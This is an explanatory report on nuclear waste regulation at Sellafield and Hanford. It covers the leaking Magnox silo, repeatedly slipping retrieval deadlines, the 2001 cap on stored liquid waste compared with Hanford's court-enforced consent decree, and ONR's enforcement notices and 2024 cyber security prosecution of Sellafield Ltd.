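Sellafield Ltd has gaps in its old waste records, and it also does not fully know the condition of its buildings and equipment. In March 2024 its database listed 18% of the most important assets as in unknown condition. The company blamed a backlog of data entry and said the true figure was 9%. Among the assets with a known condition, the share rated good or acceptable had fallen from 70% in September 2021 to 42%. Part of that fall came from cautious scoring and from changes in which assets count as most important, so the real decline is probably smaller.

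### Arguing for safety without all the facts

A safety case normally describes what a building contains and shows that the building is strong enough to hold it. Sellafield Ltd could not fully do either. ONR has accepted monitoring, retrieval in small stages and strict limits on how staff operate the equipment.

The company cannot measure the leak directly, so it calculates it from the change in water level, after allowing for evaporation and the water that staff have added. In late 2019 the margin of error was about 0.2 cubic metres a day. Some of the data arrive weeks late, so the company has added faster checks. Boreholes show how far the radioactivity has travelled. Where measurement was not possible, the company made pessimistic assumptions. Its safety case allows for a leak that is faster than the one observed, with water that is more radioactive, and assumes that it lasts throughout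 waste retrieval from the original building.

ONR's handling of the leak shows how much weight such evidence can carry. Licence condition 34 requires an operator to contain radioactive material, as far as is reasonably practicable, so that it cannot leak. After an investigation, ONR found that Sellafield Ltd had broken this condition and sent it an enforcement letter tied to ten actions. In 2023 the responsible inspector judged that the company now complied and recommended closing the issue, although the silo was still leaking at about the same rate. By then the company had shown how the leak behaved, what risk it posed and which remedies it was working on.

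This is understandable, because the law requires only what is reasonably practicable, and nobody had found a safe way to stop the leak. However, the test is based on what can be done today. If decades of delay have left a building too fragile to repair, the present operator has fewer practicable options, and so the law requires less of it.

Monitoring is no help against an earthquake, which would give no gradual warning. Reducing that danger means strengthening the building where possible and emptying it, so ONR agreed to an early start in compartment 10. The top nine metres there consist of miscellaneous waste that produces little hydrogen. The risk of a sudden release exists only while machines are disturbing the waste, so staff can make the compartment safe again by stopping. The company planned to remove the top five metres, which would fill 200 to 300 skips, or possibly as many as 500,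 and to treat the first 25 to 30 skips as a test. Starting there let it use its existing liquid nitrogen supply instead of waiting for a new nitrogen plant and ventilation system. It also adapted an existing store because the new one was unfinished.

ONR put hold points before the riskier stages and set operating limits on the work. For example, staff must stop disturbing the waste if an alarm detects too much oxygen, and they may not move the cranes when the supporting steel is colder than minus 2°C. Some limits compensate for engineering that was not ready. In February 2022, two months before the work started, Sellafield Ltd told ONR that if the water in compartment 10 dropped too far, air could get in through openings to neighbouring compartments. Altering a pipe would remove the problem, but the company postponed this until a suitable opportunity. Until then, staff had to cut the power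 to a valve and lock its electrical panel whenever they disturbed the waste.

ONR divided the remaining shortfalls into those that the company had to correct before retrieval and those that could wait. Part of the fire protection was still unfinished in March 2022 because it was difficult to install, but ONR allowed retrieval to start in April. Specialists in eleven fields, from chemical engineering to human factors, advised on the decision. They examined samples of the company's own evidence, so the arrangement depends on the company's willingness to report problems like the one with the water level.

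### Twenty-three boxes a year

The National Audit Office compared the dates by which Sellafield Ltd expected to remove most of the waste from its three most dangerous legacy facilities.

| Facility | Milestone set in 2011 | Forecast in 2018 | Milestone in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnox Swarf Storage Silo | 2036 | 2046 | 2059 |
| First Generation Magnox Storage Pond | 2034 | 2033 | 2045 |
| Pile Fuel Cladding Silo | 2023 | 2030 | 2036 |

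The 2018 figures are best estimates, while the 2024 milestones are the latest dates that Sellafield Ltd and ONR have agreed, so comparing them exaggerates the recent delay. The 2011 and 2024 columns are fairer to compare. In those 13 years, the end date for the Magnox silo slipped by 23 years. The company had 25 years left to empty it in 2011 and 35 in 2024.

Sellafield Ltd retrieved no boxes of waste from the silo in 2021/22, 19 in 2022/23 and 23 in 2023/24. If every box held its full three cubic metres, the total is 126 cubic metres, or 1.3% of the waste. At 23 boxes a year, retrieval would take more than 140 years, but the company always planned to speed up. In its most optimistic scenario, it will retrieve 546 boxes a year by the mid-2030s, 24 times as many as in 2023/24. It told the auditors that at that rate it would be confident of finishing by 2059. Staff have shown that they can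 safely pack more waste into each box than planned, which should save about 1,500 boxes, three and a half years and perhaps £1 billion.

The yearly targets gave little sign of the problem. Sellafield Ltd beat its target for the silo in 2022/23 and met it exactly in 2023/24, but the targets were only nine and 23 boxes. Across the site, the company met between 76% and 82% of its short-term targets over three years, which partly determine staff bonuses. It did badly on those for the work that reduces the hazard most, such as retrieving waste. When working out bonuses for 2022/23, managers counted one missed target as met and left another out, which led to an overpayment of £2.1 million. The National Audit Office found that Sellafield Ltd had no effective way to show how a year's work contributes to the final goal.

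Delay also costs money. Cleaning up Sellafield is forecast to cost £136 billion, near the bottom of a range from £116 billion to £253 billion. After inflation, the forecast was 18.8% higher in March 2024 than five years before, although it should fall as work gets done. Four large projects under way in 2018 had together gone £1.15 billion over their forecasts. About 90% of the excess came from three of them, which are meant to retrieve, treat or store waste from the silos. The auditors attributed almost half of the excess on the four projects to poor planning and poor work by contractors. Meanwhile the site has to maintain the old buildings, and its treatment plants may wear out before the last waste reaches them. Replacing the plants to treat the small amount left could cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

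### Parliament's verdict and the replies

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, questioned the department, the NDA and Sellafield Ltd in March 2025 and published its *28th Report* (2025) in June. The Committee found that Sellafield Ltd had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste from several buildings, including the Magnox silo. It warned that deteriorating assets were making the site "increasingly unsafe", according to The Chemical Engineer's *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns*. It had told the government in 2018 to take a firmer grip, and it now asked whether recent progress was real or "another false dawn", as Envirotec's *MPs warn of dangerous delays and soaring costs at Sellafield* (2025) reported.

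The MPs also saw "tangible evidence" of better project management, according to Construction Enquirer's *MPs back Sellafield delivery shake-up but costs spiralling to £136bn*. Sellafield Ltd now works with a small group of contractors on 20-year terms, and two of its large projects had received the government's top rating two years in a row. But the Committee said £127 million had been wasted on the paused project to replace the site's laboratory.

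The Committee estimated that the silo leaks about an Olympic swimming pool of water every three years, which fits the auditors' daily figure. The IET article *Sellafield’s intolerable risks threaten to push decommissioning bill past £136bn* dates the leak from 2018, though ONR and the auditors say it resumed in 2019. The article also reports the NDA's response that the leak is the site's "single biggest environmental issue", but that the radioactive particles are contained in the soil and do not endanger the public. ONR had likewise judged the risk low.

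The site's owner, the NDA, accepted most of the criticism. When the audit came out in 2024, the NDA's chief executive, David Peattie, welcomed it, pointed to the first retrievals from all four legacy ponds and silos, and agreed that there was more to do, according to Times & Star's *National Audit Office publish new report Sellafield nuclear site*. Sellafield Ltd's own assessment in September 2024 put work at the Magnox silo on plan, because the plan now ended in 2059, and found that the other two facilities in the table needed recovery plans.

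Parliament's record of the inquiry lists the exchanges that the Committee's 2025 report led to. Sellafield Ltd's chief executive wrote to the Committee in August about one recommendation, and the government published its formal response in September. In November the Committee's chair wrote to the department, the NDA and the company about that response. *Letter from the Chief Executive Officer of Sellafield Ltd* (Public Accounts Committee, 2025) followed on 4 December, six months after the report.

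### Are the new plans credible?

In the year to March 2026, ONR inspected the two silos and addressed the question the MPs had raised. It called the Magnox silo's approach to staffing and training "mature and well-evidenced" and said the work behind its plans was of high quality. At the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo, ONR found that planning "appears reactive" and that there was no clear model for how the silo would operate in future. It opened a formal issue to make sure Sellafield Ltd corrects this. The company is merging the two silos into one unit, which ONR expects to help.

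The good rating covers staffing, training and instructions, but the team does not have the machines to retrieve 546 boxes a year. Staffing across the site is not secure either. In 2021 Sellafield Ltd promised the Treasury it would cut 2,500 jobs by 2031, but in late 2023 it decided to prioritise its ability to do the work. In early 2026 ONR was still pursuing shortfalls in the company's evidence that it had enough people to maintain nuclear safety, while the company was running a voluntary exit scheme.

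In December 2025 ONR approved changes to the overflow arrangements in the Magnox silo's second extension, which closed a gap in the safety case. It was also following 19 periodic safety reviews across the site. It noted that facilities were generally running past their planned lives and that the company was rewriting some safety cases from scratch.

ONR planned to give Sellafield Ltd a report on the silo inspections in spring 2026 and to cover them in its next site report, which appeared in November. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) mainly covers accidents and near misses between April and September. Lead shielding blocks fell about six metres, and workers in air-fed suits had to evacuate when both their main and back-up air supplies failed.

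### Deadlines in someone else's term

Hardly any of the organisations that dealt with the first leak still exist in the same form. ONR has replaced the old inspectorate, and Sellafield Ltd has replaced BNFL as operator. The NDA has taken over ownership, and management has passed to private contractors and back. The government department responsible had three names between 2015 and 2024. The people in charge change even more often. Sellafield Ltd's chief executive and four other executives have left since 2023. The NDA had an interim chair until May 2024. The next chair, Peter Hill, stood down in April 2026, according to the NDA, and it again has an interim chair. A manager who was 40 when the company agreed the 2059 milestone will be 75 when it falls due.

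This makes a distant deadline hard to enforce. The operator cannot be in breach for decades, and it can agree a new date with the regulator before the old one arrives, as it did when they replaced the silo's 2036 milestone. Even a deadline that does arrive may pass with little notice. Under the 2011 milestones, the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo should have been almost empty by 2023, but workers only began removing waste that year.

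New managers can fairly say that they inherited the delay, and they are largely right in law, because their duty is to do what is reasonably practicable now. A regulator in this position can enforce only more immediate duties, such as fixing a gap in the safety case or training enough operators. ONR has also tried to put pressure on the owner, the NDA. In June 2023 it wrote that the NDA should do more to support Sellafield Ltd and hold it to account, and reminded the NDA of its own legal duties.

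The National Audit Office recommended that Sellafield Ltd develop a way to show that it is making effective progress towards decommissioning the site. For now, the company prefers to judge itself by whether new equipment is ready when needed. That is a reasonable test at this stage, and it helps that some of the dates are close. As of June 2024, the plant for treating and packaging silo waste was due in February 2027 and the first part of the silo's machinery project in November 2027. Both were already nearly five years or more behind schedule.

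## Legal limits and deadlines for liquid waste at Sellafield and Hanford

Sellafield Ltd does not have to stop any work it wants to do if it falls behind in emptying the Magnox silo. The regulator once had more leverage over another waste at the site, a hot and highly radioactive liquid, because the operator was still producing it. In 2001 the nuclear inspectorate capped the amount in storage. At Hanford, a former plutonium works in Washington state, production had already ended, and the state government relied on deadlines that a federal court could enforce. Neither the cap nor the deadlines have produced the promised results on time.

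### A liquid that needs constant cooling

The nitric acid left over from reprocessing, called highly active liquor, contains most of the radioactivity of the used fuel. It holds fission products (the fragments of split atoms), some heavier radioactive elements and some solids (Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, 2019). The fragments give off heat as they decay, so the operator has to cool the storage tanks constantly.

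*What World Nuclear Waste Report doesn't say about UK*, an article by Roche in an anti-nuclear newsletter, says that in a long cooling failure, the liquid waste in Sellafield's tanks would start to boil after 12 hours, and the tanks would dry out after three days and release radioactivity. It also cites a 2002 estimate that the tanks held about 2,400 kilograms of caesium-137, 80 times as much as Chernobyl released. This compares everything in the tanks with only what escaped at Chernobyl, so it doesn't show how much an accident at Sellafield would release.

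The storage plant has to keep running because its cooling system prevents the accident. The lasting remedy is vitrification, in which workers mix the liquor with glass-forming materials, heat it and let it set into solid blocks that cannot boil or leak. According to ONR, Sellafield's Waste Vitrification Plant has three production lines and has been in service since 1991.

### The cap of 2001

An official advisory committee recommended in 1992 that BNFL, which then ran Sellafield, vitrify the liquor as soon as reasonably practicable. In 1995 BNFL told the inspectorate that it aimed to cut the stock to a small working buffer by about 2015. Greenpeace asked the inspectorate how it would justify accepting the company's own date in *The storage of Liquid High Level Waste at Sellafield* (2000), a list of questions for the regulator.

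The inspectorate accepted it and, on 31 January 2001, issued a Specification, a written instruction under the site licence, requiring BNFL to reduce the stock to 200 cubic metres by 2015. The inspectorate was then part of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. *HSE Publishes Sellafield 'One Year On' Report* (2001) described the Specification as "a legal requirement to take action" that formalised a programme BNFL already had. Officials also promised to review the strategy every two years for further reductions. Condition 32 of the licence, on the accumulation of radioactive waste, provides for such orders by obliging an operator to keep its waste within any limits on quantity, type and form that the regulator specifies.

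Ireland, which lies across the sea from Sellafield, followed the matter closely. A minister set out the schedule for reducing the site's liquid waste in an account to the Oireachtas (2005), the Irish parliament. The permitted stock started at 1,575 cubic metres and had to fall by about 35 cubic metres a year until 2012, then rapidly to 200.

This schedule left most of the reduction to the last three years. The limit would fall by about 385 cubic metres over the first eleven years and by about 990 over the last three, more than nine times as fast. An operator could therefore comply for a decade without showing that it could make the much faster reductions required at the end. According to the Irish minister's information in 2005, the company was complying.

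The cap tied the clean-up to production. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that the stock depends mainly on how much liquor reprocessing creates and how much the site turns into glass (Hansard, 2002). To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the stock is at its limit, the limit falls by 35 cubic metres a year, and the glass plant removes 200 a year. Reprocessing may then add 165. If breakdowns halve the glass plant's output to 100, reprocessing may add only 65, a cut of 61%. Each fault in the glass plant would therefore reduce the company's reprocessing work, which gives it a commercial reason to fix the plant quickly.

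In the last three years of the schedule, when the limit fell by about 330 cubic metres a year, the glass plant in this example could not keep up even if reprocessing stopped. The real schedule made sense only if reprocessing was nearly finished by then and the glass plant was working well.

A regulator can use a cap of this kind safely because the operator can stop reprocessing, which makes new liquor, while still cooling the tanks and running the glass plant. A general order to shut down would have affected both the work that adds to the hazard and the work that contains it.

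The separation is not perfect, though. The operator has to store fuel it does not reprocess, usually under water, where the magnesium casing of Magnox fuel corrodes just as the swarf does in the silo. Holding back reprocessing to protect the liquor tanks therefore makes the problem in the fuel ponds worse.

### Why the regulator raised the limit

In 2011, four years before the deadline, ONR raised the permitted stock to almost three times the earlier limit, according to Roche. One reason was that new liquor would keep arriving after 2015. The inspectorate had set the original limit expecting reprocessing to finish by about then, but breakdowns and other problems had delayed it. ONR also argued that a higher limit would give Sellafield "the flexibility to accelerate the hazard reduction".

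This made some sense, since a strict cap would have left more old fuel corroding in the ponds. But the inspectorate had warned in 2000 that any shortfall against the 2015 target would be "publicly unacceptable", and the cap was supposed to make the operator slow production if the clean-up fell behind. The inspectorate had based its deadline on the operator's own forecast. When the clean-up fell behind that forecast, ONR changed the cap because the alternative was to halt work that also reduced a hazard.

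ONR also changed the unit of the limit. The 2001 cap was in cubic metres of liquid, but the level ONR recommended in 2011 was 5,500 tonnes of uranium, which measures the stock by the amount of fuel it came from. The new unit has a technical advantage, because an operator can reduce the volume of a liquid by evaporation without removing any radioactivity. But the change makes it hard for outsiders to compare the two limits.

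Roche's own attempt shows how hard it is to work out the stock's volume from its mass. ONR's chief inspector reported in 2019 that the stock was about 5,750 tonnes. Roche converted this to 484 cubic metres using a fixed ratio of tonnes to volume, which gave a little over twice the original target. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority recorded 1,236 cubic metres in April of the same year, about six times the target. The liquor was probably more dilute than Roche assumed. The recorded volume is the better evidence, and it was above even the roughly 1,190 cubic metres that the 2001 schedule would have allowed in 2012.

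By April 2022 the stock had fallen to 1,060.5 cubic metres, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (2023). It had fallen by about 59 cubic metres a year since 2019. At that rate, it would not reach 200 cubic metres until about the end of 2036, more than twenty years late.

The plans have also become less ambitious. In 2019 the authority expected to remove a further 856 cubic metres, which would have left about 380. In 2022 it expected to remove only 397, which would leave about 664. The remainder is liquor at the bottom of the tanks. The operator will not remove this liquor until it has washed out the plant, and it had not confirmed how it would do this. The authority also said the plans did not allow for the glass plant's reduced performance.

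Problems at the glass plant have continued. In its report on the six months to March 2026, ONR recorded that operations at the high-level waste plants had paused after a series of lifting incidents, and that it was monitoring the company's improvement plan. Inspections of fire safety and cooling water had gone well, so the operator seems better at containing the liquor than at turning it into glass.

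Sellafield has since stopped reprocessing fuel. This improved safety by ending the main source of new liquor, but it also removed the commercial pressure that the cap was meant to create, because a slowdown in glass-making would no longer delay profitable work. The regulator is now in much the same position as at the silos, where it can inspect, demand repairs and agree new dates.

### Hanford and its three sets of promises

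Hanford made nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for the American nuclear weapons programme. Its underground tanks, a few miles from the Columbia River, hold 56 million gallons (about 212,000 cubic metres) of radioactive and chemical waste. This is more than 130 times the volume of liquor that Sellafield could hold in 2001, though much of Hanford's waste is far less radioactive. The 149 single-shell tanks are prone to leaking, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Feds say they have way to clean up nuclear waste site faster*. Workers are moving their contents into 27 stronger double-shell tanks for storage until treatment.

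The US Department of Energy owns Hanford and is responsible for its cleanup. In 1989 it signed the Tri-Party Agreement with the federal Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State's Department of Ecology (Ecology). The agreement set dated targets, called milestones, including a series for turning the tank waste into glass. The Department of Energy has to report on them twice a year, as in its *January 2025 Semiannual Project Compliance Report* (2025).

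Ecology sued the Department of Energy in 2008 because it had missed its tank waste deadlines for years, according to *Holistic Agreement*, a page by the campaign group Hanford Challenge. The lawsuit led to a consent decree in October 2010. A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, so a party that breaks it has to answer to a judge. The decree's main goals were to build and start up a treatment plant, empty 19 single-shell tanks, and make the department report on progress and delays.

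The plant was designed to send waste first to a Pretreatment Facility, which would separate it into a small, highly radioactive part and a much larger part of low activity. Separate buildings would then turn each part into glass. By the time of a court fight over the schedule, the department had found several serious problems with the Pretreatment Facility. In March 2016 the court amended the decree to require that the plant treat its first radioactive waste by the end of 2033 and that the complete plant be in initial operation by the end of 2036.

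The Army Corps of Engineers concluded in 2018 that the main deadlines would be difficult to meet even with large funding increases over many years. In September 2019 the department gave the state formal notice that ten milestones were at "serious risk". The decree requires such warnings, and this one came 17 years before the final deadline. Sellafield Ltd has no comparable duty to a court for its 2059 milestone at the Magnox silo.

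### The renegotiation

Ecology's director had already proposed broad talks in May 2019. Mediation ran from 2020 to 2024 and took more than 100 sessions. In their *Joint Motion to Modify Consent Decree* (2025), the Washington State Department of Ecology and the U.S. Department of Energy agreed to look for a way around the Pretreatment Facility by feeding waste more directly into the building for highly radioactive waste, with some of the pretreatment coming later. In a parallel change to the Tri-Party Agreement, the Department of Energy agreed to empty 22 tanks in the western part of the site by 2040, according to the trade publication Weapons Complex Monitor. It will mix the less radioactive waste from these tanks into grout, a material like concrete.

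Unusually, the two sides kept the 2033 and 2036 deadlines in the deal but marked them with an asterisk and a note that they expected to have to change them. In the same motion, they called the current dates for the Pretreatment Facility and the full plant "unachievable". The department will submit a detailed schedule for the high-level waste building in 2028, and the parties will negotiate any new date for that building within six months. They will settle the dates for pretreatment and the full plant once the high-level waste building is running.

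The state had some reason to accept a deadline that both sides expect to miss. Any new date set in 2025 would have been another guess, like those made in 2010 and 2016. Keeping the old date preserved the state's legal claim, because the department still has to comply until the court says otherwise. The state also obtained some nearer targets. The department now has to bring the low-activity part of the plant to full production within three years of its start, whereas previously it did not have to do so until the whole plant was operating.

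The federal court had approved the changes by 10 January 2025, when the Washington State Department of Ecology (2025) announced that the agreement was final. Before that, the public had 120 days to comment, and the agencies held three public meetings and consulted Native American tribes. The motion records complaints about the time and cost of the clean-up in general, but no objections to the basic changes. By the time the public could comment, the parties had spent four years negotiating in confidence. They told the court that confidentiality had allowed them to be candid, but it also meant the public first saw the plan when it was nearly complete.

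### How often the deadlines moved

Court records show how the decree's main deadlines have changed since the 2016 amendment.

| Deadline | Changes since March 2016 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Begin testing the low-activity plant without radioactive waste | 2 | 29 November 2024 |
| Finish starting up the low-activity plant with radioactive waste | 2 | 15 October 2025 |
| Empty nine more single-shell tanks | 1, plus another for two of the tanks | May 2028, or December 2040 for the two tanks |
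| Reach initial operation of the complete plant | 0 | 31 December 2036 |

That makes at least six changes in four court orders, and both sides agreed to all of them. Three came from a single order in July 2022, when the court added 579 days to several milestones because of the pandemic, in the case it still lists as *Washington State v. Bodman et al*. In 2025, the deadline for starting up the low-activity plant moved by another 75 days, for a total of 654. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Modifying Amended Consent Decree* (2025), the judge recorded that the state also needed more time for its own regulatory steps.

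The only date in the table that has not changed since 2016 is the one both sides call unachievable. The number of times a deadline has changed is therefore a poor measure of how much trouble the work is in. The deadlines that changed were close and the work was nearly done, so a delay of a few months made them achievable. The department met the first deadline in the table with about a week to spare, and the plant began making glass from real waste in October 2025.

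A smaller deadline under the Tri-Party Agreement, for the department to decide where the waste from the 22 western tanks would go for grouting, has also moved. The parties moved it to the end of 2025, but by June 2026 The Spokesman-Review was reporting it as 1 July. Unlike changes to the decree, such a change does not need a judge's signature.

### Glass, grout and full tanks

Construction of the glass plant began in 2002, and the plant first made glass from tank waste 23 years later. In its first year it treated just over 250,000 gallons, according to 610 KONA's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant (VIT) Celebrates Treatment Milestone*, a local radio report from October 2026. That is about 0.4% of the waste in the tanks. Monthly output rose from 30,000 gallons in May, a record at the time, to 39,000 in September. By October 2028 the department has to treat about 170,000 gallons a month, more than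 four times the September figure.

The plant has two melters, tanks that heat the waste and glass-forming materials to about 1,150°C. Workers had trouble running both at once, partly because too much oxygen was leaking in. The department is switching the glass-forming materials from a watery mixture to a dry powder, which leaves more room for waste. Ricky Bang, its deputy manager for tank operations, expected the change to improve performance by 50%. On September's output that would give under 60,000 gallons a month, so the department also needs both melters to work steadily.

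The slow start has held up the system that removes most of the radioactive caesium before the waste goes to the glass plant. That system can treat about 100,000 gallons a month, but the department stopped it in February 2026 because the tank that receives its output was nearly full. In June the department hoped to restart it in August. By then the pause would have delayed the treatment of about 500,000 gallons.

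A shortage of space also threatens efforts to empty the leaking tanks. Crews have emptied only 24 of the 149 single-shell tanks, according to Seattle DJC's *Hanford completes 24th tank waste retrieval*. The next retrieval, due to start in November, needs 1.5 million gallons of space in the double-shell tanks, more than any one of them can hold.

Full tanks also limit storage at Hanford. Sellafield's storage limit was meant to slow the production of new waste, but Hanford no longer produces any, so its lack of space instead delays the removal of waste from the tanks most likely to leak.

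The department's answer is to turn part of the pretreated waste into grout and ship it to another state, while the glass plant continues with the rest. Tim Walsh, the federal official in charge of the clean-up, argued for this in a newspaper column, *A call to accelerate Hanford cleanup now*. He put the cost of disposal at under $50 a gallon with grout, against roughly $1,200 now, and pointed to a federal site in South Carolina that has treated 13 million gallons with a combination of glass and grout. Walsh has an interest in the cheaper route, which would also reduce the load on a plant that his department is struggling to run.

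Ecology refused in May 2026. Its director, Casey Sixkiller, wrote that the plan would divert money and staff from other work without treating any more waste. The state also fears that grouting would take waste the glass plant needs. Once a melter is running, the operator cannot turn it off until the end of its working life, so a shortage of waste would be a serious problem. The state does not oppose grout in principle, and has agreed to the grouting of waste from the 22 western tanks and of leftover waste from the glass plant.

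The dispute depends on how much pretreated waste there will be. In November 2026 the department broke ground on a larger pretreatment system. Together with the existing one, it should prepare 3.6 million gallons a year, while the glass plant can take about 2 million at most, according to 610 KONA's *New Hanford Breakthrough Treatment Will Triple Tank Cleanup Speed*. If both figures hold, the glass plant will be unable to use about 1.6 million gallons a year, and Ecology's objection will look much weaker. But the new system is not yet built and the glass plant is not yet running at full output, so the state has reason to wait before agreeing.

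### What a cap can do and a judge cannot

The Sellafield cap depended on the operator wanting to keep producing. In principle, this puts better pressure on the operator than a distant deadline, because the company that can fix the problem faces the consequences of falling behind within months. Evidence that it worked is harder to find. The stock did fall, but BNFL had announced the same target in 1995, before any order required it. The clearest evidence would be years in which the operator limited reprocessing to stay under the cap, but ONR's decision in 2011 is evidence against the cap having had this effect.

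Equal annual steps might have worked better. The limit would have fallen by about 98 cubic metres a year from 2001 and reached roughly 600 by 2011. An operator that could not keep up would have run into the limit within a few years, while it still had plenty of reprocessing to lose. The actual schedule's slow start delayed this until reprocessing was in its last years and the regulator itself wanted the remaining fuel out of the ponds.

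The Hanford decree gave the state, an outsider, the considerable power to take a federal department to court. It also made the department admit early that its plan was failing. The deadlines seem to have helped with projects that were nearly ready, since the parties argued about weeks and months and the plant did start.

There was no design for the complete plant that the department could afford to build, and a court could not create one by ordering it. Judges have recognised this limit. The motion cites an earlier appeal ruling that changes to a decree should take account of "what is realistically achievable by the parties". The court also does not control the money, because Congress sets the budget each year. According to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025), Hanford needed $6.15 billion in 2026 to stay on schedule, and even with that funding the state expected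 the work to last until 2086.

The judge also could not usefully order any operation to stop. Closing the tank farms would leave the waste where it is, and closing the glass plant would prolong the problem. The state could seek penalties, but the money would come from the same public funds as the clean-up.

The decree has one clear advantage over the Sellafield cap in that changes to it leave a public record. The department cannot move a deadline without the court's approval, and anyone can read the old date, the new one and the reasons for the change. Significant changes also require public comment. ONR could revise the Sellafield limit on its own authority, and when it did, it used a unit that made the increase hard to compare with the original promise.

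## Enforcement notices and the 2024 prosecution of Sellafield Ltd

Waste limits and court-ordered deadlines are rare. In ordinary years ONR relies on inspections, letters, notices and the occasional prosecution. In most industries the threat of closure backs these measures, but ONR cannot credibly threaten to close Sellafield.

### A faulty fire alarm

ONR's inspectors found that the ageing fire alarm and detection system at the First Generation Magnox Storage Pond, one of the two legacy ponds, did not meet legal requirements. Sellafield Ltd suspended operations at the pond, stepped up its fire watch and kept non-essential staff out, according to ONR's *Fire safety improvements required at Sellafield* (2022). On 15 November 2022 ONR served an enforcement notice that gave the company fifteen weeks to repair or replace the system.

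The company missed the deadline by nine days, with ONR's agreement. It had installed a wireless alarm to provide the required cover while engineers designed a permanent hard-wired system. ONR closed the notice on 9 March 2023 (ONR, *Sellafield complies with fire enforcement notice at First-Generation Magnox Storage Pond*, 2023).

Enforcement notices work well for this kind of fault. Inspectors could see what was wrong, and the company could buy a remedy within months. Sellafield Ltd also had reason to hurry, because it could not resume work at the pond until it had dealt with the alarm. ONR had reason to accept a quick substitute, since suspending work at a legacy pond delays emptying it.

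Concerns about fire safety remained elsewhere on the site after the repair. Three months after ONR closed the notice, its inspectors gave the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo an amber rating for protecting people from fire, according to ONR's *Sellafield site inspection ID 52603* (2023). They rated the silo's operating rules, instructions and maintenance green.

Inspectors returned to the pond in February 2026, partly to follow up on the notice. According to ONR's *Sellafield - Inspection ID: 54040*, the inspector was satisfied that the company understood what had caused the earlier enforcement and had learned the lessons. Maintenance records were in good order and the rating was green. But three years after ONR closed the notice, the pond's alarm was still obsolete, and the company was relying on compensatory measures until it had fully installed a new system.

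By then the same pond had received another notice. In April 2025 workers noticed that the coating had worn off flexible lead shielding on the machine that handles the pond's waste skips. The damaged sheets had released lead oxide, which is poisonous but not radioactive. ONR found no evidence of harm to workers, and gave the company until 12 December 2025 to repair and regularly inspect the sheets (*Improvements required at Sellafield after lead oxide release*, 2025). Further enquiries found damaged sheets at several other places on the site. The notice applied only to the pond, but ONR said it expected the company to review the rest.

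Both notices dealt with a specific fault. The wider problem was that old equipment had worn out before anyone replaced it, and a notice about one alarm or one machine can do little to fix that.

### The cyber security case

No single repair could fix the problems with Sellafield Ltd's computer security. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require the company to follow a security plan that it writes and ONR approves. ONR enforces this plan much as it does a safety case.

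The company failed to follow its plan in three ways, according to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024). On and before 19 March 2021, it had not arranged for an authorised tester to carry out the yearly checks of its operational technology, the computer systems that run plant and equipment. On and before 1 March 2022, it had not arranged these checks for its ordinary IT systems. On or before 18 March 2023, it had failed to adequately protect sensitive nuclear information on its network.

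ONR announced on 28 March 2024 that it would prosecute Sellafield Ltd, according to IOM3's *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty to cyber security offences*. The company pleaded guilty to all three offences that June, in the first prosecution under the 2003 regulations.

The prosecution told the court in August that ONR had pointed out the problems for years. IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024), a copy of a Financial Times report, describes some of the evidence. In late 2022, independent testers working at ONR's request found weaknesses that could have let hackers into the network. In April 2022, a subcontractor had emailed himself 4,000 documents, 13 of them marked "official sensitive", and the system had not flagged the transfer. The company said that most were his personal files and that it had lost no official sensitive information. Dalton's *Sellafield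 / Operator Ordered To Pay Nearly £400,000 Over Cybersecurity Failings* (2024) reports that the court also heard that 75% of the servers were vulnerable.

Martin's *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* reports that the company had assured ONR it had carried out the annual checks when it had not. This is especially awkward for a regulator that relies on what operators tell it.

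The judge, Paul Goldspring, called the failings serious but noted that there was no evidence of harm. ONR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The Guardian had reported in December 2023 that groups linked to China and Russia had broken into the site's systems, which the company and the government denied. The lack of evidence is less reassuring because the subcontractor's unnoticed email suggests that the company's own monitoring was not good.

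Paul Greaney, for the defence, said that an intruder who took over the systems could not have caused a catastrophe. ONR was also concerned about delay. One of its inspectors noted in 2023 that a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, could affect the work to reduce the site's worst hazards. IT operations might take up to 18 months to return to normal. A cyber attack could make the site more dangerous by delaying work at the old silos, even if it released no radioactivity.

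Goldspring put the company's culpability at the high end of medium. According to Martin, he attributed the shortcomings to the sector's difficulties in recruiting qualified staff. ONR had blamed cost-cutting, a claim the defence rejected. On 2 October 2024 the judge fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs.

### Fining a company that the state owns

The law allowed an unlimited fine, and ONR did not ask for a particular sum. According to Dalton, Goldspring said he had taken into account the guilty plea and the company's "public funding model".

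The English Court of Appeal had already considered what a fine does to a publicly funded body in *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), when two companies appealed against fines they considered excessive. Sellafield Ltd had been fined £700,000 after four bags of radioactive waste went to an ordinary landfill site. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, had been fined £500,000 over a level crossing collision that left a ten-year-old boy with a severe brain injury.

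At that time three multinational companies owned Sellafield Ltd through a consortium and took its profits. In 2012 Sellafield Ltd had revenue of £1.6 billion and a profit of £29 million. The fine was a little more than a week's profit. The judges thought it would hurt the shareholders enough for them to make the directors correct the failures, and they dismissed the company's appeal.

Network Rail had no shareholders to punish because it put its profits back into the railway. A large fine would "in effect inflict no direct punishment on anyone", the judges wrote, and might harm the public, because either taxpayers would make up the money or the railway would have less to invest. Sellafield Ltd has been in much the same position since the NDA took it over in 2016, as a fine takes money from a publicly funded clean-up and returns it to the state.

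The judges still thought that fining public bodies could reduce offending, reform the offender and protect the public, provided that the fine made an impression on the directors. They added that cutting executives' bonuses after poor safety performance would show the court that a company was trying to reform. At Sellafield, by contrast, the £2.1 million overpaid in bonuses for 2022/23, during the period of the cyber offences, was more than six times the cyber security fine.

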